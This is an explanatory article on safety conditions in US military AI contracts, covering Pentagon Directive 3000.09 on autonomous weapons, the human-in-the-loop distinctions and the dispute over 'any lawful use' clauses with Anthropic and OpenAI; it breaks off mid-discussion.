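# Safety conditions in military AI contracts and what "human oversight" means in practice

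## What are safety conditions in a military AI contract, and where do they come from?

A safety condition in a military AI contract is a term that limits what armed forces may do with an AI system they buy, or that requires a person to take some step before the system's output leads to action. Examples include a ban on fully autonomous weapons and a rule that an officer must approve each strike. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that technology sellers routinely restrict their customers, for instance by region or industry. Military customers are a harder case because the government that signs the contract also interprets the laws it must obey and keeps much of its use of the product secret.

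On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four companies that build large general-purpose AI models. The money was for "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon did not specify the missions, though it had earlier named intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection as areas of interest. The Pentagon also did not promise to spend the full $800 million. OpenAI's award had become public a month earlier, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

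### Five layers of limits

Five kinds of rule can restrict what a soldier or analyst does with one of these models: the law, Pentagon policy, the contract, the company's usage policy and the model's built-in safeguards.

The law applies regardless of a contract's terms. Congress, the courts and treaty negotiators make and change it. For example, the law of war obliges every force to distinguish combatants from civilians, and the Fourth Amendment limits government searches. A soldier who breaks the law of war can face a court-martial, and a judge can halt an unlawful program. But little of this law deals with AI. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, finds significant gaps in the law on AI-enabled domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the government is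 also the first and often the only interpreter of what is lawful at the moment of use.

Pentagon policy fills some of the gaps. The main rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is internal policy, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. If a service member violates a directive, the chain of command deals with it. An AI company has no contract claim unless its contract refers to the directive. Policy also determines what the Pentagon's buyers may sign. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered them to put an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the military use a product for anything the law permits, into AI contracts within 180 days. The government can also impose conditions on the company. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports on an October memo to acquisition leaders supporting President Trump's directives on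 "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI.

The contract binds only the parties who signed it. Government contracting officials and the company negotiate its terms. What happens after a breach depends heavily on the kind of contract they chose. Most federal purchases fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook of standard clauses that lets the government end a contract for its own convenience or order changes without the company's agreement. Tillipman explains that a company that thinks the government has broken the terms must typically keep performing and seek relief afterward, and that this relief is usually money. A ruling in the company's favor can come long after the use it objected to.

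Anthropic described its July 2025 award as a different kind of contract, a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement." Tillipman notes that press reports suggest the Pentagon has used the same form for much of its recent dealing with AI companies. Other transactions, which Congress created for NASA in 1958 and later extended to the Pentagon, are legally binding contracts that are exempt from most procurement law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, officials may add, amend or leave out clauses that a standard contract must contain, including those on termination and disputes. The usual federal disputes process does not apply unless the parties write something like it into the agreement. A company with bargaining power can therefore get conditions, and remedies for breaking them, that no standard contract would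 offer, though a company with less power may get neither.

The governing statute, U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, counts a pilot or a new military application of commercial technology as a prototype, so an AI model already on sale to the public can qualify. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024. Officials value these agreements because they attract companies that would otherwise avoid defense work.

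Congress gets advance notice only of prototype agreements above $500 million. Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a training page for Pentagon buyers, tells them to value each agreement separately when determining who must approve it. By that method, four awards of $200 million each fall below the $500 million threshold. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon can move to full production without a new competition if it chose the original participants competitively. It may then switch to a standard contract, as ten of the 18 weapon programs GAO examined planned to do. A safety condition from the prototype phase carries over to the new contract only if the parties write it in.

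A company can write and change its usage policy on its own. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids developing or operating software for the "targeting, fire control, or engagement" functions of weapons. It applies to direct customers and to end users of other companies' products that include Anthropic's model, Claude. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, suspend, or end their access.

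The same policy lets Anthropic sign contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists the criteria, which include the safeguards against misuse, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. The public policy is therefore a poor guide to what a military customer may do, because that depends on the negotiated terms, which are mostly secret.

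The last layer is technical. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor use. Together these measures make up the safety stack. The company builds it and can update it as long as the model runs on servers the company can reach. OpenAI has said that its Pentagon deployment is cloud-only partly for this reason. When a safeguard works, it blocks a prohibited request without anyone having to go to court. Tillipman thinks this may, on paper, be the most meaningful protection. It is also an obvious thing for a customer to negotiate. Documents obtained for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) show the Pentagon seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates," though OpenAI and the Pentagon both call that text a draft and deny that it reached the signed contract.

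These layers can contradict one another. A conflict between a contract and the law is easy to resolve, because no contract can make an unlawful act lawful. It is much less clear what happens when a contract allows any lawful use but the safety stack blocks a lawful request. Tillipman raises this question about OpenAI's agreement and finds no answer in the terms OpenAI has disclosed. The Pentagon can change its directives on its own, as can the companies with their usage policies, but both sides must agree to the terms of a contract. Most of the dispute in 2026 was over the contract's wording.

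### How a model reaches a military user

In the simplest arrangement, the developer signs with the Pentagon and supplies the model directly. Often, though, the user reaches the model through someone else's product. The CDAO announcement listed several, including an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage, the Pentagon data platform Advana, and Maven Smart System, which the defense software company Palantir supplies. Anthropic said in 2025 that Palantir had integrated Claude into work on classified networks, and that a version for national security customers ran on Amazon's cloud.

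The route matters because each additional company adds a contract. When Palantir puts Claude inside its own system, one agreement links Anthropic to Palantir and another links Palantir to the government. Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon may then not govern the use. Tillipman argues that rights and remedies are scattered across these contracts, and that an outsider who doesn't know which structure applies can't judge whether a prohibition is enforceable.

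Obligations, even flat bans, can also weaken as they pass from the AI developer through its customer to the end user. In commercial terms from March 2024, Anthropic (2024) made its usage policy part of the contract and reserved the right to update it. The direct customer had to comply with the policy, but only had to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its own users did. These were ordinary business terms, and a defense integrator may have negotiated stricter or looser ones.

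Allies depend on the same supply chains. Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir, according to Rosen, so a dispute between the US government and Anthropic can disrupt a British system whose users have no contract with either.

### From general bans to negotiated terms

AI companies used to rely more on published bans. In 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon and later led to Maven Smart System. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens resigned. That June Google published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people, but in the same document it promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and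 search and rescue.

OpenAI's rule was broader. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the rewritten policy barred users from harming themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer, more universal principles, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, read the change as a move from safety toward legality, since much military activity is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought it left room to support military operations that didn't involve developing weapons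 in the narrow sense.

Google followed in February 2025, removing its vows on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Google's own post, *Responsible AI*, does not mention the deleted pledge. It justifies the revised principles by arguing that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. Google replaced its list of forbidden applications with a promise to assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the risks.

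Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as warning of possible military activity, while the bans on designing or using weapons stayed in force. According to Rosen, the Pentagon accepted the company's restrictions when it made its award to Anthropic in July 2025. It came to oppose them the following winter and labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge overturned the decision in August, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

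The evidence only partly supports the view that strong rules have given way to weak ones. OpenAI's old ban was plain, but while it was in force the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it against the Pentagon. A negotiated condition can be more exact and can come with a remedy, but the public has lost the ability to read the rule. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, calls the companies' current policies vague and changeable in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, and thinks the vagueness is useful to executives who want to keep their options open.

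### In, on and out of the loop

Many conditions concern what a person does between the machine's output and the use of force. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop an individual attack, although somebody still chose to switch the system on.

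Civilian rules also distinguish between approving and supervising. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review an AI's medical recommendation before it reaches a patient or decides a treatment. For dangerous machinery, it requires someone who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. In the military context, Shoker reports that governments and experts do not agree on what counts as an adequate "human in the loop" in practice, so two parties can sign a contract containing that phrase and expect different things.

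The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships is an old example. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer assesses the threat, and the gun fires, while the crew supervises and can shut it off. Phalanx entered service around 1980, long before today's AI models. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether a person or the machine takes the last step, so the software can be quite simple. Newer examples use machine learning. The Intercept cites an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software.

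A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. The leading example is Maven Smart System, which includes Claude. Tillipman, citing the Washington Post, writes that it proposed targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran. These systems don't fire weapons, so a contract can ban fully autonomous weapons and still allow them, no matter how many targets they propose or how briefly a person reviews each one. Rosen points out that militaries already use such systems in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and that neither law nor policy has adequately addressed the harm they may cause civilians.

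Some products are hard to place on either side. Shoker discusses a Pentagon drone-swarm trial, first reported by Bloomberg, in which an OpenAI model turns spoken orders into digital instructions. The model does not choose targets or fire weapons. If only the drone counts as the weapon, OpenAI has supplied a translation tool. But a rule against helping to build weapons would seem to cover the model if the weapon is the whole chain from the spoken order to the explosion, since the model is part of that chain.

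## Does US policy require a human to approve each attack?

No, the Pentagon's main rule on the subject, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not require a human to approve each attack, and it does not contain the phrase "human in the loop." Its central sentence requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

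The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says the standard requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously."

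Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, quotes an unnamed official who said that, according to the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." That is wrong if "in the loop" means approving each attack. The official may have been counting the decision to launch, but by that definition almost any weapon has a human in the loop, because a person activated it.

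### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets. Autonomous weapon systems do both by themselves once activated. They include operator-supervised systems, which are designed to let a person end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." This arrangement roughly matches having a human on the loop.

The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Most writers equate this with having a human in the loop, though the two correspond only roughly. The operator has to decide only which targets or groups to engage. The directive lets the weapon find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact.

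That decision can cover several attacks. The directive's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. An operator who selects a formation of ten tanks makes one decision that may lead to ten strikes. So even in the category with the most human involvement, Pentagon policy does not require separate approval for each attack. But a general class of target, or a type such as one model of tank, does not count as a specific target group.

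Whether a homing missile counts as semi-autonomous under the directive can depend on how the crew uses it. A "lock-on-after-launch" missile switches on its seeker only when it is near its target, and then finds the target itself. The directive counts this as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the only targets in the seeker's view are those the operator selected. The same missile would be hard to fit under that definition if the crew fired it with little idea of what lay ahead of it.

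Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives a newer example. The defense company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target the drone finds. By that account, the military uses a drone capable of autonomous operation as a semi-autonomous weapon.

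Outsiders can't settle such questions by inspecting the hardware. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, without a data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes.

### The senior review, its exemptions and its waiver

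Autonomous weapons generally need approval twice from three senior officials. The first approval comes before formal development, which starts once a preliminary design exists. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. At this point they are mostly judging a design and a set of plans. The directive tells them to verify, among other things, that:

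- the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment in the way the military expects to plan and use the weapon;
- the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and will otherwise stop or ask the operator for more input;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the developers have planned realistic tests, including against an enemy who tries to fool the weapon;
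- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second approval comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official as one of the three approvers. The three now need evidence from trials that trained operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the actual controls, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's data, use or surroundings that could make it fail, and a full legal review must be complete. A weapon bought as a prototype needs this approval too, because putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding.

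An approval lapses if a new version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The directive doesn't define "substantially," which matters for software that developers update often. The armed service that wants the weapon submits it for review. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the service asks.

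Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks by hitting equipment such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by hitting equipment;
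- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

The Phalanx gun fits the second exemption. Exempt weapons must still follow the directive's rules on design, testing and legal review, and officials must document why an exemption fits. The two exemptions for supervised weapons cover only equipment as targets, so a sentry gun that chose people as targets by itself would need the senior review even if a guard watched it and could shut it off.

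The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in a case of "urgent military need," at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The waiver clause covers the review and its checklists. The rule on human judgment is in a different paragraph, so on paper it still applies after a waiver, but the reviewers will not have checked that the weapon meets it. The directive sets no time limit on waivers.

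Congress has added some reporting duties. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the defense law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of a waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must name the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues consider it a gap that the Pentagon need not report again if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. An earlier law requires yearly reports to the same committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

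The public knows very little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, seven years after the Pentagon created it. When the group asked whether that was still true, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes officials repeatedly giving similar answers. The directive requires approval or a waiver for any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon has not said publicly whether it has granted either. Just Security thinks the directive is naturally read to mean that the military does not currently authorize any such weapon, but the text does not go that far.

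Some Pentagon leaders were confused too. According to Lawfare, they mistook the original 2012 review for a bureaucratic barrier to building any autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and the working group, and the document grew from 15 pages to 24. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague process into one officials could follow, without adding major new limits on the weapons. A clear procedure can also make approval easier to get.

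The three officials who conduct the senior review must verify that a weapon's AI will be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a GAO study of how far ten military AI projects followed six tenets that grew out of those principles. In the October 2026 survey, most projects had taken at least initial steps, but four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. This is weak evidence about the senior review itself, because the sample is small, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. But it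 suggests that the expertise such a review needs is scarce.

### A munition launched at an area

Suppose a commander knows that the enemy has moved air-defense radars into a valley, but not where they are. A crew programs a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, to search a five-kilometer square for 30 minutes and attack any source of a certain radar signal. Ten minutes after launch, it detects the signal and destroys the radar emitting it. Nobody chose that particular radar or knew at launch whether the munition would find one. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, works in much this way, and according to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

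The munition in the example is autonomous because the crew picked a type of target and a place rather than a specific target group. It isn't defending a base or a ship, so no exemption applies, and it needs the senior review. All the human judgment goes into the decision to launch. The commander has to consider whether the signal reliably marks an enemy radar or could also come from a civilian airport, who lives near the places where an enemy crew would park a radar, and how long those answers will hold. A commander who has good answers can satisfy the directive even though no one approves the strike itself.

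Small changes in how the crew uses the munition change its category, as the directive's definitions imply:

| How the crew uses it | What a person decides | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It attacks any matching radar in the area, with no link to an operator | Whether, where and for how long to search, and for what type of target | Autonomous | Yes |
| It does the same, but an operator watches and can call off an attack | The same, plus whether to intervene | Operator-supervised | Yes, because the use is offensive |
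| It goes after one radar battery that the operator has already located | Which battery to attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| It sends back an image and waits for approval | Whether to attack each target | Semi-autonomous | No |

The last two rows assume a munition with no autonomous mode. If the Pentagon means to use it both ways, it needs the review.

In the first row, the limits on area and time replace much of the supervision an operator would otherwise provide. An ambulance or a second radar is less likely to turn up after launch when the search is short and the area is small. The directive requires the weapon to stay within the limits the commander intends, and otherwise to stop or ask for input. If the enemy is jamming radio signals, it can only stop. But the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A crew could choose a fifty-kilometer square and six hours, and the directive does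 not define when a judgment made at launch becomes too old or too general to count.

### What falls outside the directive

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. It also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems."

Officials have discussed the exclusion of cyber operations more openly than any other. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters that other policies already governed the development and use of cyber systems, and that the Pentagon saw no need for a further requirement here (DefenseScoop, 2023). An AI agent that broke into an enemy network and chose what to disable there would therefore need no approval under this directive, though the other policies may require it.

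The last exclusion matters more for the AI models in the 2026 contracts. A decision-support system such as Maven Smart System is not itself a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it as a standalone product. The directive does cover the same function when it is built into a weapon, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes pointing out potential targets to operators. Two programs could rank the same list of buildings for the same officer, and only the one that is part of a weapon system would have to meet the directive's standards for testing and for displays that operators can understand, though the law of war covers both. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of April 2026 the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. On the public record, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy therefore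 did not govern most of what these companies sold it.

Some lawmakers want to close that gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House draft of the next defense bill would require guidelines for software that recommends targets or materially influences decisions about using force.

### Why the standard is flexible

The US government has defended the vagueness as deliberate. A 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between different functions of the same weapon.

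The strongest case for this view is missile defense. A ship's crew may have seconds before impact, and few people would want a rule that a person must approve each shot, because the Phalanx gun would often fire too late. A drone hunting vehicles near a town is a very different situation, and it would be hard to write one fixed requirement that suited both. The US government also argues that automated targeting can spare civilians by making strikes more accurate, and that it may have to build such weapons if its rivals do.

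Paul Scharre, now at the think tank CNAS, led the Pentagon group that drafted the original 2012 directive. In its introduction to Scharre (2023), a breakdown of the revised text published in *NOTEWORTHY*, CNAS calls the revision the first major update since then. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive prohibits no particular weapon and only sets requirements. Both descriptions are fair, because the revision changed the procedure considerably but left the limits almost the same. Horowitz later told NOTUS that officials had written the text to adapt to new technology.

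Human Rights Watch accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having policies for autonomous weapons, but finds it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems they raise. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, warns that the directive could make the weapons easier to develop instead of controlling their development. Both groups describe the policy much as Horowitz does, as regulating how the Pentagon may acquire autonomous weapons without ruling them out, but they disagree with Horowitz about whether an internal procedure is enough.

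Secrecy weakens the defense of "appropriate" as a flexible standard. Such a standard gets its meaning from the cases in which people apply it, as "reasonable care" does through the published decisions of civil courts. The Pentagon does not publish its senior reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers applying the standard have ever stopped a weapon or changed its design. The directive's wording on failures is also flexible. It defines minimizing failures as cutting unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," and officials decide what is acceptable.

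None of this shows that the reviews are lax. Human Rights Watch asks for more transparency and for clarity about who decides when a weapon needs review. The Pentagon could provide some of both without adopting a ban.

### "Meaningful human control"

In United Nations debates, a common alternative to the Pentagon's phrase is "meaningful human control." It has no settled definition either, and Just Security finds the two equally ambiguous. But control suggests continuing influence over what the weapon does, whereas a person can exercise judgment once, in advance, and then not intervene. The Congressional Research Service makes this distinction, explaining that the US standard does not require manual control of a weapon, only broader human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use it.

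For the crew in the valley, the Pentagon's phrase means knowing the munition and its limits, studying the area, applying the law of war and then deciding whether to launch. After that, they may have nothing left to do. Under a strict reading of meaningful human control, someone would also have to know enough about the particular radar to decide on that attack, and be able to call it off. A launch with no data link would not meet that standard, because no one could call off the attack.

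On a looser reading, tight limits on area, time and target type are a form of control. The two phrases then mean nearly the same thing, because the directive already requires weapons to respect such limits. The remaining difference is between "meaningful" and "appropriate." "Meaningful" seems to exclude an operator who clicks "approve" with no information and no time to refuse. "Appropriate" might exclude that too, but it also leaves room to conclude that some weapons need no approval after launch.

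The wording would matter more if it were in a treaty. Since 2014, the United States has taken part in talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions are made by consensus. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban, which the United States does not support. A UN policy paper set the goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. According to Just Security, the talks had made modest progress as of July but had not met their core goals, partly because governments disagree about what the weapons are.

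### The update ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The order is part of *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a White House memorandum on speeding up the use of AI in national security. As of early December, no updated text appears to be public, and there is no public confirmation that the Pentagon issued one or missed the deadline. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest the public can read. Some members of Congress may know more, since the Pentagon must explain any change to the defense committees within 30 days.

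The order sets only broad requirements for the new text, which must account for fast-changing AI and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." The text must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making sure that AI is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to supervising a weapon than to approving its attacks. The memorandum doesn't mention the standard of appropriate human judgment or direct the Pentagon to drop it.

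In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would move too fast and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for details of what officials were considering. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he told NOTUS that Congress could help by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

The Pentagon is meanwhile planning a headquarters for these weapons that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star commander. It is due to start operating by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a November 30 memo about the plan.

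Just Security recommends that the update make the existing definitions more precise without replacing them. It focuses mainly on the term "specific target group." For example, a brigade might send a drone swarm after a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks may have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the swarm hits something unlawfully during that search, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

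A tighter definition would affect which weapons need the senior review, but it would not require anyone to approve each strike. If a scattered formation still counts as a group that the operator selected, the swarm is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the review. If it doesn't count, a swarm that the Pentagon intends to use this way is autonomous, and the three officials must review it.

The proposal also asks the Pentagon to specify which categories newer uses of AI fall under. Scale AI, for example, promotes what it calls "agentic warfare," in which AI agents plan and carry out tasks and offer commanders courses of action. Just Security says it is unclear where this fits in the current categories. It expects that decisions may come to be spread across a network of weapons and sensors, while the directive's definitions still apply to one weapon system at a time.

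## What is the difference between banning a use and allowing "any lawful use"?

A use prohibition, which AI companies call a "red line," forbids a named use whether or not the law allows it, while an any-lawful-use clause permits any use the law allows. The two have the same effect on uses the law already forbids, such as deliberately attacking civilians. They differ on lawful uses that a company objects to, most clearly autonomous weapons. As Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. A company that wants to keep its model out of them therefore needs a contract term stricter than the law.

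The Constitution and several statutes restrict domestic surveillance, but according to Warren, the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the Pentagon could run that data through a model unless a law forbade the analysis.

### The instruction of January 9, 2026

In a six-page AI strategy memo, Hegseth told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by July 8, into any contract through which the Pentagon, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025, buys AI services (Department of War, 2026). The order covers contracts with integrators such as Palantir as well as those with AI developers, but it could not by itself change what a developer and an integrator had already agreed. According to a law-firm note on LexBlog,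 the new language had not yet been publicly released, and no standard clause appears to have become public since.

Hegseth's immediate reason was that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." In the rest of the memo, he argues for speed. He describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where imperfect alignment means that a model does not reliably behave as people intend. He also asks for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. That deadline would be hard to meet if each new model came with its own list of forbidden missions that lawyers had to check before anyone could use the model.

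The Pentagon's case also rests on who should decide. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, describes a chain of accountability that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. An AI company's executives are outside that chain. Voters can't remove them, and they can change their usage policies overnight. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Khlaaf told Biddle that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations," including what guardrails to put on a state's military use of AI.

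Leaving everything to the law has two main problems. First, as Rosen and Tillipman point out, the law on military AI is thin and the government is the first to interpret it. Second, a model may not be reliable enough for a use that is lawful. A developer might oppose putting its model in a weapon because the model makes too many mistakes, which is an engineering judgment. The Pentagon can consider that judgment in its own testing, but an any-lawful-use clause gives the developer no say.

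The June memorandum took the policy further by telling agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or prevent its use. It also tells them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the memorandum as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

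The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower, since it concerns a company's *capability* to prevent use. A written ban doesn't itself disable a model, but a company that can end the contract after a breach and then withdraw its model arguably has that capability.

### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks, and it published part of the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, one of which is no use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract wording that is supposed to secure this red line is longer and has more conditions.

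The published text begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes," provided that the use is consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and "well-established safety and oversight protocols." The first condition repeats "lawful," and the military sets its own operational requirements. The protocols could restrict use further, but the text doesn't name any. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, call this the fuzziest part of the sentence. They argue that no such protocols exist yet and that it would be hard to deny the military the power to write them.

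The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons," but this limit applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control."

The word "independently" allows any arrangement in which a person plays a large enough part, but the published text does not define how large. An officer who approves each strike clearly does enough, and one who watches 30 drones on a screen and could stop any of them might too. The Pentagon could even argue that a model was not acting independently if a crew had launched the weapon an hour earlier and limited where it could search. OpenAI could reply that "independently" must refer to the moment when the weapon chooses its target, since otherwise the word would exempt every weapon that a person switches on.

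"Direct" seems to mean giving a weapon its instructions. It probably doesn't cover a model that ranks targets for an officer, summarizes the intelligence behind them, or writes software that engineers later install in a drone. The wording is also narrower than the ban Anthropic wanted, which would have blocked the use of Claude for *developing* fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

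What a ban covers can depend heavily on how a verb such as "control" is read. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that OpenAI's bid for voice-command work in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. Passing on a commander's order is not clearly controlling a drone, but interpreting a vague order, such as "clear the ridge," comes closer.

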